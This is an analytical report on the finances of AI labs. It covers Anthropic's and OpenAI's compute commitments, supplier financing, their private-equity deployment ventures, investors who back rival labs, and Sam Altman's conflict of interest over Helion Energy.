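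This kind of funding can create a conflict of interest inside the lab. An engineer choosing between Amazon's chips and Google's should ask which will do the job better for the money. If using more of Amazon's capacity also unlocks $5 billion of investment, the finance department has a reason to prefer Amazon whatever the engineer finds. Anthropic told investors that raising money through an IPO could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources. The statement suggests that supplier funding had limited its choices, although companies selling shares naturally describe the benefits of the sale.

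### Why the published totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to $900 billion, largely because they count different things. The lowest total comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes capacity that Anthropic expects to receive later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a higher estimate by MarketWatch.

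| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | *The Wall Street Journal*, in thezvi | Cloud contracts in the draft prospectus, over seven to ten years |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts in the October prospectus: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda |
| $518 billion | CNA | Six partners in the draft: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
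| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, in IBTimes UK | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | All purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

The $900.9 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, since it is the company's own and the most recent. However, it overstates what Anthropic must pay. Infobae reports that when the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. But the total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

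### How long a lab could pay without revenue

Spread evenly, the $450 billion in cloud contracts comes to about $64 billion a year over seven years, or $45 billion a year over ten. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised. At that rate, the contracts alone would take between 66% and 95% of revenue, before leased chips, salaries or marketplace fees.

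Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $79.4 billion from its IPO, according to Hindustan Times, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to about $237 billion. The table shows how long each sum would last if revenue stopped completely.

| Payments | With $131.8 billion | With $237 billion |
|---|---|---|
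| $45 billion a year | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |
| $64 billion a year | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Anthropic's own schedule to 2030 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The bottom row uses the filing of 10 November, which shows $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. That total includes leases as well as cloud contracts and covers little more than four years, so it is not equivalent to the *Journal*'s $450 billion. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a similar estimate of about $103 billion a year for the five largest contracts once suppliers have delivered the equipment.

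These calculations leave out staff, taxes and every other cost, which makes Anthropic look safer than it is. They also assume that it won't cancel or renegotiate any contracts or borrow any money, which makes it look less safe.

Because Anthropic has millions of users, its revenue is more likely to stop growing than to disappear overnight. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion. Adding the $237 billion and subtracting the scheduled payments leaves roughly $74 billion. At the early 2026 rate, channel fees would take about $49 billion of that, leaving $25 billion for all other costs over more than four years. That might be just enough, but not if Anthropic also bought the Google chips that aren't included in the schedule.

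According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. The calculation is roughly consistent with that, since Anthropic could survive a stall. But he made this statement before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, and outsiders cannot check the forecast behind it. A lab must also keep paying if it pauses training.

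### OpenAI's payments to related parties

OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so the public knows its contents only through the press. The most detailed figures concern related parties. These are people or companies, such as large shareholders, whose ties to a firm are close enough that its dealings with them need special approval or disclosure.

Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) credits the following figures to The Information, a technology news outlet. In the first quarter of 2026, related parties received 45% of OpenAI's spending and 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mainly the computing needed to run its models for customers. They also paid OpenAI $758 million as customers, twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares. It had also promised to buy about $665 billion of chips, energy and data-centre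 capacity.

Wallstreetcn's account is second-hand and hostile (its headline describes OpenAI as Altman's private cash machine), so its exact percentages may be unreliable. The $665 billion figure also appears in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026). OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, show a similar pattern. According to capefearadvisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue that year went to Microsoft.

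Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, was also its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so most of OpenAI's computing spending had to go to Microsoft. The size of those payments does not show that OpenAI paid too much. The totals also do not show how much, if any, of the money went to companies in which Altman has a private stake, such as the chipmaker Cerebras.

The payment in shares is harder to assess because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange and so have no daily market price. Paying this way saves OpenAI cash and gives the supplier a direct interest in OpenAI's valuation. If the two sides value the shares too highly, the supplier has sold its computing for less than the accounts show, and if they value them too low, OpenAI has overpaid.

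Wallstreetcn presents the $665 billion as a hidden debt, because OpenAI's balance sheet shows no borrowing and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. OpenAI's accounting is ordinary, since companies do not normally record a promise to buy services as a debt before they receive the services. But anyone who read only the balance sheet would badly underestimate what OpenAI has promised to pay.

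### Following one dollar through Nvidia

In circular financing, a company spends an investor's money on the investor's own products. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It also has stakes in dozens of other AI companies, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, and Jing notes that one of them is the cloud company CoreWeave.

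Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar renting Nvidia chips from Lambda. Lambda then spends 60 cents (an invented figure) on more Nvidia chips, and the rest goes to electricity, buildings and profit.

| Payment | What the payer records | What the recipient records |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays Anthropic $1 | An investment of $1 | $1 of new capital |
| Anthropic pays Lambda $1 | $1 of costs | $1 of revenue |
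| Lambda pays Nvidia $0.60 | Chips worth $0.60 | $0.60 of revenue |

Lambda and Nvidia have reported $1.60 of revenue between them, although nobody outside the loop has bought anything. In effect, Nvidia has exchanged some chips and 40 cents of cash for $1 of Anthropic shares. This is a good trade for Nvidia if Anthropic does well, but if Anthropic fails, Nvidia's earlier revenue will have made demand for its chips look stronger than it was.

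Nobody can trace a real dollar this way, because Anthropic's bank accounts also hold payments from its customers. Comparing the investment with the bill is more useful. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, so Nvidia's $10 billion could cover at most 12% of the full amount. The next table makes the same comparison for companies that Anthropic pays directly.

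| Supplier | Funding it has provided or offered | Anthropic's commitment to it | Funding as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $33 billion | $110 billion | 30% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | About $161 billion | 26% |
| Google | $20 billion | $121.3 billion | 16% |
| Microsoft | $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |

The funding column leaves out Google's investments before 2026 and the shares that Microsoft and Broadcom bought alongside the IPO. Including them would raise the percentages somewhat. Some of the money that suppliers invest does return to them through the contracts, but most of the money to pay each supplier still has to come from customers or other investors.

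### Renting from a rival

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to rent computing capacity at two groups of data centres, according to SpaceX's prospectus as cited by capefearadvisors. This first agreement comes to about $45 billion over three years. Further deals, the latest in October, raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reports.

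The first agreement lets either company leave on 90 days' notice, and Infobae reports that the notice can begin in March. Anthropic could therefore stop paying if demand fell, which it can't do with Amazon or Google. But SpaceX could also take the chips back, perhaps to train a new version of Grok, and Anthropic would have three months to find replacements while computing power is scarce. SpaceX has a strong reason not to do this, because it would give up at least $15 billion a year.

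Jing argues that this leverage could distort Anthropic's behaviour even if SpaceX never uses it. For example, Anthropic might avoid undercutting Grok on price or keep quiet about xAI's safety record. No one has reported either, and outsiders would find such restraint very hard to detect. The rapid growth of the deals suggests that Anthropic either thinks the risk is manageable or could not get enough capacity elsewhere.

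Anthropic's prospectus describes a plan, called Anthropic Direct, to lease chips in data centres that outside partners run for it. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The plan is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on companies that compete with Claude, but it would also make Anthropic more dependent on Broadcom, a chip supplier that offers it more financing than any of its other infrastructure partners.

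### Ordinary supplier finance or artificial demand

Companies in many industries lend customers the money to buy their products, as carmakers routinely do. According to UA.News, D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria argues that Broadcom has to offer financing to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large customers in the same way.

Suppliers can also lose money on these deals. In a $63 billion arrangement announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference. With $10 billion outstanding and a sale price of $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion, so it has reason to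 check that Anthropic will have customers.

The guarantee also has critics. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes that Google's chips suit fewer users than Nvidia's, which would make them harder to lease to someone else. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

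There is good evidence that customers want what Anthropic sells. The company reports that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. It would have had little reason to pay those prices if it were buying computing only to please its investors. Its revenue per dollar of computing also rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

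Serving customers accounted for only about 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Much of Anthropic's demand for computing is therefore a bet that better models will increase sales, and current customer demand cannot show whether they will.

A lab's customers and the price of its funding can help to distinguish ordinary supplier finance from artificial demand. Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, supplied about 9% of its revenue in 2025, so most of its revenue came from elsewhere. Broadcom's 9% interest rate is close to the roughly 8.5% at which Anthropic's junior debt trades, according to thezvi, so it looks more like a commercial loan than a favour. It would be more worrying if a lab paid for capacity that sat idle, paid an investor more than other suppliers charge, or could meet its bills only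 when its suppliers put in more money.

The evidence so far points to real demand at Anthropic, but too little is public to judge whether the same is true of OpenAI. The bigger test will come after September 2027, when Anthropic's average annual payments rise by about two-thirds. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Yahoo Finance that he expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then begin to slip back into losses.

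## Private equity ventures and investors who back rival labs

To pay for the computing they have ordered, OpenAI and Anthropic need many more business customers, but many businesses lack the engineers to put AI to use. In May 2026, each lab announced a new company, funded largely by private equity firms, to supply those engineers. A private equity firm raises money from investors such as pension funds, buys companies with it and tries to sell them later at a profit. The companies it owns or controls are its portfolio companies. A lab that wins over one private equity firm can gain introductions to dozens of customers at once.

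### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, known as DeployCo, on 11 May. OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of investment and 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The consulting firms McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (separate from Bain Capital) also invested. Fiegerman and Singh report in *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI* that the deal valued DeployCo at $10 billion before the new investment. $4 billion would therefore buy about 29% of the company. OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it.

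DeployCo sends engineers to work inside a customer's business. It plans to charge for their work, take a share of revenue from the products they build, and co-own some new products. It began by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and specialists, and later bought another firm, Northslope. Zhao (赵), in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that DeployCo had hundreds of engineers but was still choosing its first customers. It planned to give priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI.

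### The guaranteed return

In March 2026, OpenAI offered prospective investors a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to its newest models. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, attributed these details to unnamed people familiar with the talks. The investors would hold preferred equity, which entitles them to be paid before other owners. Anthropic offered private equity firms no guaranteed minimum return.

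The final deal appears to have kept the guarantee. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported on launch day that investors would get the 17.5% minimum return and that their profits were capped. OpenAI mentioned neither term in its announcement, and the cap's level is not public. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* adds that OpenAI itself guarantees the return and that investors can leave after five years.

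The meaning of the 17.5% is less clear. The *Financial Times* described it as an annual return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*, but Reuters could not confirm this. Axios described a "17.5% gain" on leaving after five years, which could also mean a single gain for the whole period. The table gives illustrative calculations for both readings, assuming that the guarantee covers exactly $4 billion and that the investors keep their 29% stake.

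| Meaning of 17.5% | Guaranteed value after five years | Value of DeployCo at which the stake is worth that much |
|---|---|---|
| One gain for the whole period | $4.7 billion | About $16 billion |
| 17.5% of the original sum each year | $7.5 billion | About $26 billion |
| 17.5% a year, compounded | About $9 billion | About $31 billion |

The 17.5% is much more likely to be an annual return than a single gain. A single gain of that size would amount to only about 3.3% a year over five years, and Reuters' sources called the offer significantly higher than usual for preferred equity. If the return compounds and the investors' stake is worth $6 billion after five years, OpenAI would have to cover a shortfall of roughly $3 billion. If DeployCo is worth more than about $31 billion by then, the guarantee would cost OpenAI nothing.

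The guarantee shifts some of the pressure to sell from the funds to OpenAI. A fund guaranteed 17.5% gains little by steering its portfolio companies to DeployCo unless DeployCo returns more than that, and even then the cap limits the gain. OpenAI must cover any shortfall, so it has a strong reason to make DeployCo grow quickly.

No published evidence confirms that the offer of early access was kept. OpenAI writes that DeployCo's engineers will "build for where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed". That suggests advance knowledge of coming models but does not promise customers access before release. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes both labs' ventures as giving private equity firms "first-look operational access to frontier AI" but cites no contract term. If the offer was kept, companies owned by DeployCo's investors could get new models before their competitors.

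### Anthropic's venture

Anthropic announced its own services company on 4 May. *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (Anthropic, 2026) describes intended customers such as community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems. The venture has $1.5 billion in commitments. Anthropic and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each promised $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). The remaining $450 million would come from other backers, including Apollo, General Atlantic and Sequoia Capital.

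If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic holds about 20% of the venture. It would therefore have less control than OpenAI has over DeployCo, but also less at risk. Two people told Reuters that ventures like these could take on the high upfront cost of engineers before the labs went public. A company normally has to include in its own accounts all the costs of a business it controls, so OpenAI would benefit less from this than Anthropic.

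In May, the venture bought Fractional AI, a consulting firm that Blackstone had already used across its portfolio. In July, the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic, with Fractional's founders in charge (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Hornstein's *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* reports that it has since bought another consultancy. In October, Anthropic agreed to back a separate European consultancy with the London private equity firm Hg. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) reports that the consultancy will work with Hg's portfolio companies and was due to open by the end of the year.

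### From a fund's investment to an installed model

Anthropic's announcement gives the example of a network of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on paperwork. Suppose a private equity firm owns such a network and has also invested in Ode.

The firm's managers first have to decide whether Ode is a good investment. They owe that judgement to the pension funds and others whose money they manage, who will lose money if Ode fails. (If DeployCo failed, the guarantee would pass much of the loss to OpenAI and its shareholders.) The managers may also want to invest because joining a venture is a visible way to show a clearer AI strategy. Some private equity investors told Reuters that buyout firms were under pressure from their own backers to do so.

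The firm then introduces Ode to the physician network. Private equity firms usually have seats on their portfolio companies' boards and a say in who runs them, so the network's chief executive may find it awkward to decline. The firm's representatives on the board should ask which supplier would serve the network best, because a bad choice harms the network, its lenders and any other shareholders. If the firm holds the network in one fund and its Ode shares in another, a contract that suits the firm as a whole could also hurt the investors in one fund and help those in the other.

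Next, Ode's engineers study how the network works, decide which tasks AI should take on and build the system. The network relies on their judgement because it lacks the expertise to check it. But Anthropic part-owns their employer, which describes itself as "Claude-first". This means that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it cannot, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. If the engineers choose the wrong model, the network pays for a worse system, and the system's errors affect clinicians and patients. Correcting the choice later is expensive. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Reuters that switching to a competitor becomes much harder once a company has built a customised model into its systems.

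The engineers also learn a lot about how each customer works. OpenAI says that DeployCo will help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and bring them to more organisations. Anthropic plans "templates" that it can reuse at other firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*. Reuse makes the next project cheaper, but a customer with an unusually good way of working might not want its competitors to learn it. How much of this knowledge the engineers can reuse depends on contracts that neither venture has published.

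If the system works, the private equity firm benefits because the physician network becomes more profitable and Ode gains a paying customer. The firm's two interests conflict only if another supplier would have served the network better. Suppose an independent consultancy offers an equally good system for $1 million a year less, while Ode would earn $2 million a year in profit on the contract. The next table shows what the firm gains and loses by choosing Ode. All the figures are invented except the 20% stake, which matches Blackstone's share of the money promised to Ode.

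| | Physician network | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly profit | –$1 million | +$2 million |
| Private equity firm's stake | 90% | 20% |
| Firm's share of the change | –$0.9 million | +$0.4 million |
| Company's value as a multiple of yearly profit | 10 | 40 |
| Change in the value of the firm's stake | –$9 million | +$16 million |

If the firm considers only yearly profits, it should choose the independent consultancy, because it owns far more of the clinic network than of Ode. But if it plans to sell its stakes, it may prefer Ode, because buyers tend to pay more per dollar of profit for a fast-growing AI company than for a chain of clinics. A firm's large stake in the customer therefore offers some protection against a poor choice, but not always enough. DeployCo's investors have less incentive to favor it, because the guarantee and the cap make their returns depend less on its sales.

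Ode is trying to charge customers for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. This could shift more of the cost of failure to Ode and protect the physician network from paying for a system that did not work. It would not help the network much if the system worked but a competitor's would have worked better.

No published account describes a portfolio company that bought from either venture against its own interests. This is only weak evidence that the conflict is harmless, because both ventures are new and because privately owned companies rarely explain in public why they chose a supplier.

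### Funds that own the software AI may replace

Many of the same private equity firms own companies that sell business software by subscription. They bought these companies expecting customers to stay, accept higher prices and spend more every year. Foley & Lardner argues that the AI tools the ventures install will reduce what the software companies can charge and how many customers they can reach. The law firm says this conflict exists within one fund family, and sometimes within a single fund.

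A firm might own both a retailer and the company that sells the retailer its stock-control software. If Ode's engineers build a replacement, the retailer saves money and Ode earns a fee, but the software company loses a customer. The firm's appointees to the software company's board still owe a duty to that company's other shareholders, although Delaware law protects such deals if independent directors approve them.

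The firm could also err in the other direction, discouraging the retailer from replacing an outdated product in order to protect its software company. The retailer would be worse off, and outsiders would see only that it had kept its old supplier.

Private equity firms can reply that AI threatens their software companies whether or not they invest in a venture. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, OpenAI Team with Private Equity to Rev Up AI Adoption* describes their portfolios as "loaded with software firms vulnerable to an AI wipeout". For such a firm, a stake in DeployCo or Ode is partly a hedge against those losses, and the venture's engineers may help its software companies adapt. This is a good reason to invest, but it does not settle what the firm should do when two of its companies have conflicting interests.

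### Whether customers can still choose

The ventures could also weaken competition between AI suppliers. Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026) objects that most of these deals are built around standardising on one family of models. It quotes IBM's argument that businesses need a mix of models, and notes that IBM would like to sell to the same customers. A portfolio company that adopts Claude because its owner invested in Ode may never find out whether GPT or Gemini would have suited it better. If enough companies do the same, rival labs have fewer customers to compete for.

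The ventures still reach too few businesses for this to matter much across the market. OpenAI says that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, while more than a million already use OpenAI's products. Those 2,000 are probably larger than average but still a small part of the market. The danger is greater for an individual company whose owner chooses for it.

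Portfolio companies may also be free to choose another supplier. Neither lab has announced a rule requiring them to buy, and Ode uses rivals' models when it needs them. Ode's technology chief, Eddie Siegel, told TechCrunch that the choice of model is only one part of a project, according to Inc. Russia. The consulting firms have not committed to a single lab either. Bain & Company (2026) announced in August that it had become a "Global Premier" partner of Anthropic, three months after OpenAI named it as an investor in DeployCo.

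Fractional AI, by contrast, ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI after Anthropic's venture bought it, according to Inc. Russia. The change of owner seems to have led Fractional to drop the lab, though it might have had other reasons, and leaving the partnership does not stop its engineers from using OpenAI's models. Even so, a customer that hired Fractional in April got AI advice from an OpenAI partner, while one that hires Ode now gets it from a company that prefers Claude.

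Defenders of the ventures say that the main difficulty is installing AI, and that a customer with no engineers had little choice to begin with. In the joint announcement, *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs* (Business Wire), Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, calls the shortage of skilled installers one of the most significant bottlenecks to AI adoption. Inc. Russia reports that Blackstone had tried both large consultancies and small specialist teams in its portfolio companies and found none that combined high quality with the capacity to grow.

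The experience of the Spanish bank BBVA is some evidence for this. Its staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then suggested adding AI agents to check the work of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to the BBVA manager Zhao quotes. The account is plausible, but BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo, so it has an interest in telling a success story.

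The shortage of engineers is a good reason to have more of them, but a weaker reason for them to work for a company that an AI lab owns. Anthropic already relies on independent consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte to install Claude at very large companies. The ventures have one advantage over these consultancies, which is that their engineers work closely with the labs' researchers and can prepare for new models. Customers have to weigh this advantage against the loss of neutral advice.

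Some private equity firms declined to join. Thoma Bravo, which specialises in software companies, stayed out after its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned the ventures' long-term profitability, according to a person familiar with the decision. He also pointed out that many of the firm's portfolio companies were already using AI tools. Other private equity investors told Reuters that large firms could buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic without investing anything. These doubts were about whether the ventures were a good deal, not about conflicts of interest. In April, Thoma Bravo announced its own partnership with Google Cloud, which gives its portfolio companies easier access to Gemini. Its refusal to join the ventures is therefore weak evidence about whether a private equity firm should favour one AI supplier.

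### Investors in both labs

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic bar shareholders in one lab's venture from investing in the other's, but both labs list Goldman Sachs as a backer. Axios speculates that the bank got an exception because each lab wanted its help with a public share sale.

Investors in the labs themselves overlap much more. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, traditionally avoided backing two direct competitors. *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how the race to fund AI has eroded that custom. Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI since 2021, was expected to join a funding round for Anthropic, and it later backed Ode. JPMorgan's growth investment arm held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that had invested in OpenAI and xAI, was in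 talks to add Anthropic.

A large investor in a private company often has a contractual right to see its accounts and forecasts. An investor in both labs might therefore know that one was about to cut its prices and advise the other to respond. The investor could do harm even without sharing documents, because a partner at the investment firm who has seen one lab's plans cannot forget them when discussing the other's. Michael Torosian, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts, calls information leakage "the real risk". Founders also worry that an investor might sacrifice one of its companies to help another. Bloomberg's report describes these fears but names no case in which an investor leaked either lab's secrets.

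Some investors see no conflict, because ChatGPT is sold mainly to consumers and Claude to software developers. That argument has weakened as OpenAI has promoted its coding tools and Claude has become popular with consumers. DeployCo and Ode now compete for the same kind of business customer. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter backed OpenAI and was set to invest more than $200 million in Anthropic, has dismissed the worry more broadly, arguing that good companies "win or lose on the field". He may be right that leaks seldom decide which company wins, but his firm profits from being able to invest in both.

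The labs limit leaks mainly by restricting who can see sensitive information. OpenAI shares certain financial data only with investors who have put in more than a set amount, according to a person familiar with the matter. This excludes small investors, who have the least reason to misuse the data, but not large ones such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell competing products. Anthropic published its accounts in its October 2026 prospectus, so private knowledge of its finances is now less valuable, but its unreleased models and future prices are still secret.

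Some investment firms assign different partners to competing companies and forbid them to share information. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the partners comply, and a firm's leaders may still be responsible for both investments. For example, Andreessen Horowitz had backed Ambience, which makes AI software for writing medical notes, when another of its funds invested in Ambience's competitor Abridge. Three people told Bloomberg that the firm's healthcare fund had not approved the deal. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, later met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm co-led Ambience's next funding round. The two funds evidently made separate decisions, but one person still had to manage the firm's relations with both competitors.

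A few investors have chosen one lab over its rival, including Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, which both backed OpenAI and have refrained from investing in Anthropic. The labs could require all their investors to do the same, and some start-ups have discussed stricter confidentiality agreements. But a lab that rejects every investor with a stake in its rival has to raise the money elsewhere, and OpenAI was seeking a record $100 billion when Bloomberg published its report.

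## Executives' private stakes and how conflicted deals are approved

A company whose chief executive owns part of a supplier has to decide which choices he may take part in. He cannot separate his interests the way an investment firm can when it backs two rivals and assigns a different partner to each. Sam Altman's investments are the best-documented case at a frontier lab, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought some of Altman's private finances into court.

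### Altman's portfolio

Altman built up his investments while running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that his portfolio grew to hundreds of start-ups, some of which later struck lucrative deals with OpenAI (republished by Mint as *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*). In June, the newspaper identified more than 80 of the companies and found that at least ten had or were negotiating deals with OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn. GeekWire reports that financial disclosures in the lawsuit valued his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

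He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in more companies. Lenders usually lend less against collateral that loses value, so he has reason to care what these companies are worth even if he never sells a share.

### Helion's dealings with OpenAI

Most of that $2 billion is a roughly one-third stake in Helion Energy, a Washington state start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman confirmed the size of the stake in court. The disclosures valued it at about $1.65 billion in late 2025, and Helion has since become much more valuable (Tech Times, *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion*, 2026). No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

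| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Altman becomes a shareholder, then chairman | *Journal* reporting in Mint; GeekWire |
| 2021 | He invests $375 million, three-quarters of a $500 million funding round | GeekWire |
| 2024 | OpenAI signs an agreement that could let it buy Helion's power later | Altman's testimony, in GeekWire |
| January 2025 | Helion announces a funding round, with Altman taking part, that values it at $5.4 billion | *Journal* reporting in Mint |
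| Early 2026 | Altman proposes that OpenAI invest about $500 million, and OpenAI refuses | Unnamed sources, in Mint |
| March 2026 | Altman leaves Helion's board, and the two companies sign a second agreement | Altman's post on X, in Mint; his testimony, in GeekWire |
| June 2026 | Helion raises $465 million at a value of $15.5 billion | Tech Times |

The investment Altman proposed would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its value a year earlier. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of the company. If Altman's stake had risen in line with the valuation, it would have gone from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion on paper.

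People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some employees who assessed the request doubted Helion's technology. Some also stayed out of a Slack channel about the deal, fearing that a court might one day read their messages. Helion's latest machine had missed the company's 2024 target of producing more electricity than it consumed, although Helion said the machine had reached other technical milestones.

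At the $15.5 billion valuation from Helion's June funding round, the shares that OpenAI would have bought for $500 million were worth about $220 million. Helion might have been valued higher with OpenAI's backing, but the gap is large enough that OpenAI seems to have been right to refuse.

However, OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, which the *Journal* compares to the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the second agreement, which Altman discussed in court. Because it is a right rather than an obligation to buy, OpenAI may lose little if Helion fails, although the terms are private. Helion benefits immediately because it can show investors a famous customer, which people familiar with its fundraising said it had done. OpenAI's name may therefore have helped raise the value of Altman's stake even though OpenAI invested nothing. Wallstreetcn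 puts that stake at no less than $4.1 billion after the June round.

OpenAI could have wanted the contract on its merits. It needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft, which Altman does not run, has also agreed to buy power from Helion, starting in 2028. But Wallstreetcn reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the 2024 agreement made little sense because fusion was so speculative. Zilis is a close associate of Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but her objection to relying on fusion is still reasonable. It doesn't show that OpenAI made the agreement because of Altman's stake.

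Altman told the court in May that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. OpenAI is therefore a possible future customer, with rights to electricity that Helion cannot yet produce commercially.

### What Altman's recusal covered

Recusal means withdrawing from both the discussion and the decision of a matter because of a conflict of interest. Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what this meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

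That definition still allows a chief executive to propose a deal, explain its benefits and choose who works on it before stepping aside for the vote. Altman's testimony is therefore compatible with the *Journal*'s report that the investment was his idea. He also said that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. For much of that period, he was chairman of a company that hoped to sell energy to OpenAI.

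Employees who review a chief executive's proposal know what answer he wants, and they still work for him after he recuses himself. The absences from the Slack channel suggest that some of them felt this pressure. OpenAI turned the investment down even though the recusal was narrow, but nobody outside the company knows how close the decision was.

The *Journal* reports that, besides the Helion proposal, Altman suggested in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office holds shares. People close to OpenAI later said those talks were no longer active, but discussions of a rocket-launch agreement continued into 2026.

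Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified the day before Altman. According to Hindustan Times, he said Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor was under oath and is well placed to know what Altman told the board. But he is also responsible for the board's oversight of Altman, so criticising Altman's openness would have meant criticising his own work. His testimony is about disclosure and doesn't settle whether Altman withdrew early enough.

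Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his start-ups to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. Their account and Taylor's could both be true, since Taylor joined the board after the dismissal.

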